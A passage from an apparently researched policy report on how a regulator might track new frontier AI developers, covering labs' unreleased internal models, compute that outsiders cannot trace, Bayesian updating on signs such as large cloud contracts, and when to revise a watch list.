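The EU's notice requirement is therefore the most useful of these duties for spotting a newcomer, but developers must send the notices to the AI Office. An American regulator would need the office to share them, or a similar law in the US.

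### Models that labs keep to themselves

Benchmarks cover only the models that testers can use, and the leading labs have stronger ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic said the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

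The gap now appears to be larger. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* gives two examples from mathematics. One is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased Claude model. The other is a set of proofs for hundreds of problems, which OpenAI produced with help from an internal model.

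A forecast based on public scores therefore understates how far a newcomer has to go. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months. In four months, a lab gains about 5 ECI points at the public frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year, or 9 points at the faster rate of 27 points a year used earlier for the leading labs. A newcomer 10 points behind the best public model would then be 15 to 19 points behind the best internal one. The range should be wider than this because the four-month delay is only one case.

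Public rankings could also become less informative. Some staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did this, a newcomer could reach the top of a public index while falling further behind. Outsiders may also have trouble testing the models that labs do announce. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) points out that Google itself published the first results for Gemini 4 Argon, which was available only to selected cybersecurity workers.

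Forecasters should ask separately who will have the best public model and who will have the best model overall, including unreleased ones. The first question has a clear answer on a fixed date. The second matters more for safety but may take months to settle, and some labs' internal models may never become public. Newcomers can have unreleased models too, so a company such as Safe Superintelligence should stay on the watch list even though it has no benchmark scores.

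### Compute that outsiders cannot trace

Total chip sales give a rough check on what the trackers miss. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. Its median estimates for the five leading labs add up to 6.1 million, which leaves about 10 million for everyone else. Most of that remaining capacity probably runs ordinary cloud services, advertising and smaller AI models. But a 10^27 FLOP training run would need only about 3% of that capacity for 100 days, so the totals can't rule out an undisclosed project.

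State projects are especially hard for outsiders to follow. Epoch AI's site data come mostly from the United States, and its *2025 impact report* (2026) listed satellite tracking of China among the programmes that would need larger donations. Epoch AI has since published a study of a Huawei data centre in China. Governments can add intelligence that private researchers lack.

Developers may also spread one training run over several sites. A tracker that measures each site separately then understates what the developer can train, so adding up capacity by user is better. The new US rule similarly counts linked data centres together.

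A watch list should also include a probability for a company that nobody has listed. Five developers joined the ECI's top five between the end of 2023 and August 2026, and all five had released models before they joined. The rule of succession therefore gives a 1/7, or 14%, chance that the next entrant will have released none.

### Updating the probability when a sign appears

Suppose a neolab has a 6% chance of reaching the frontier within two years, the base rate estimated earlier. It then signs a cloud contract large enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Assume that 70% of the companies that will reach the frontier sign such a contract first (the hit rate), and that 10% of those that won't also sign one (the false-alarm rate). Bayes' rule gives

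new probability = (0.06 × 0.70) / (0.06 × 0.70 + 0.94 × 0.10) = 0.042 / 0.136 = 31%

Among 1,000 such companies, 42 would sign such a contract and succeed, while 94 would sign one and fail. A company that never signs one has about a 2% chance of succeeding.

Nobody has measured these rates, and the false-alarm rate affects the result most. A false-alarm rate of 5% would give a result of 47%, and a rate of 20% would give 18%. Raising the hit rate from 70% to 90% increases the result only from 31% to 36%. A forecaster should therefore spend more time studying companies that showed a sign and failed than collecting more success stories.

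Later signs often repeat what earlier ones showed. Suppose the company then starts hiring many engineers, and that future entrants are usually twice as likely to do this as other companies. Counting the hiring as separate evidence would raise the probability from 31% to 47%. But a company that has just rented thousands of chips will probably hire engineers whether or not it is going to succeed. If, among companies with such a contract, 90% of future entrants and 80% of the others hire this way, the probability rises only to 33%.

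If each of 40 companies has a 6% chance of reaching the frontier, the regulator can expect 2.4 entrants. At the same rates as before, the contract sign would flag an average of 1.7 of them, along with 3.8 companies that will not reach the frontier. The regulator can manage five or six close reviews, but it needs other signs to find the entrants that the contract sign misses.

### When to revise the list

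A full review every three months is a reasonable default. If newcomers become competitive at random times, a yearly review would find them six months late on average, which is longer than the four-month lag that defenders should plan for. A quarterly review would find them about six weeks late. Satellite images rarely need checking more often, since large sites take a year or more to build, but contracts and releases can change the assessment within days.

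Some events should trigger a review at once:

- A company that is not a frontier developer obtains enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run.
- An unlisted developer releases a model within seven ECI points of the best public one, about half a year of progress.
- A larger company buys a listed one or hires most of its senior researchers.
- A government changes its rules on chip exports, cloud access or publishing weights.
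- A regulator receives notice of a large training run, or a developer discloses an internal model far stronger than its public ones.

The regulator should keep companies on the list for at least three years, because Moonshot took about that long to reach the top five. It should also record every sign and what the company went on to do. After a few years, it could use that record to replace the assumed hit and false-alarm rates with measured ones.
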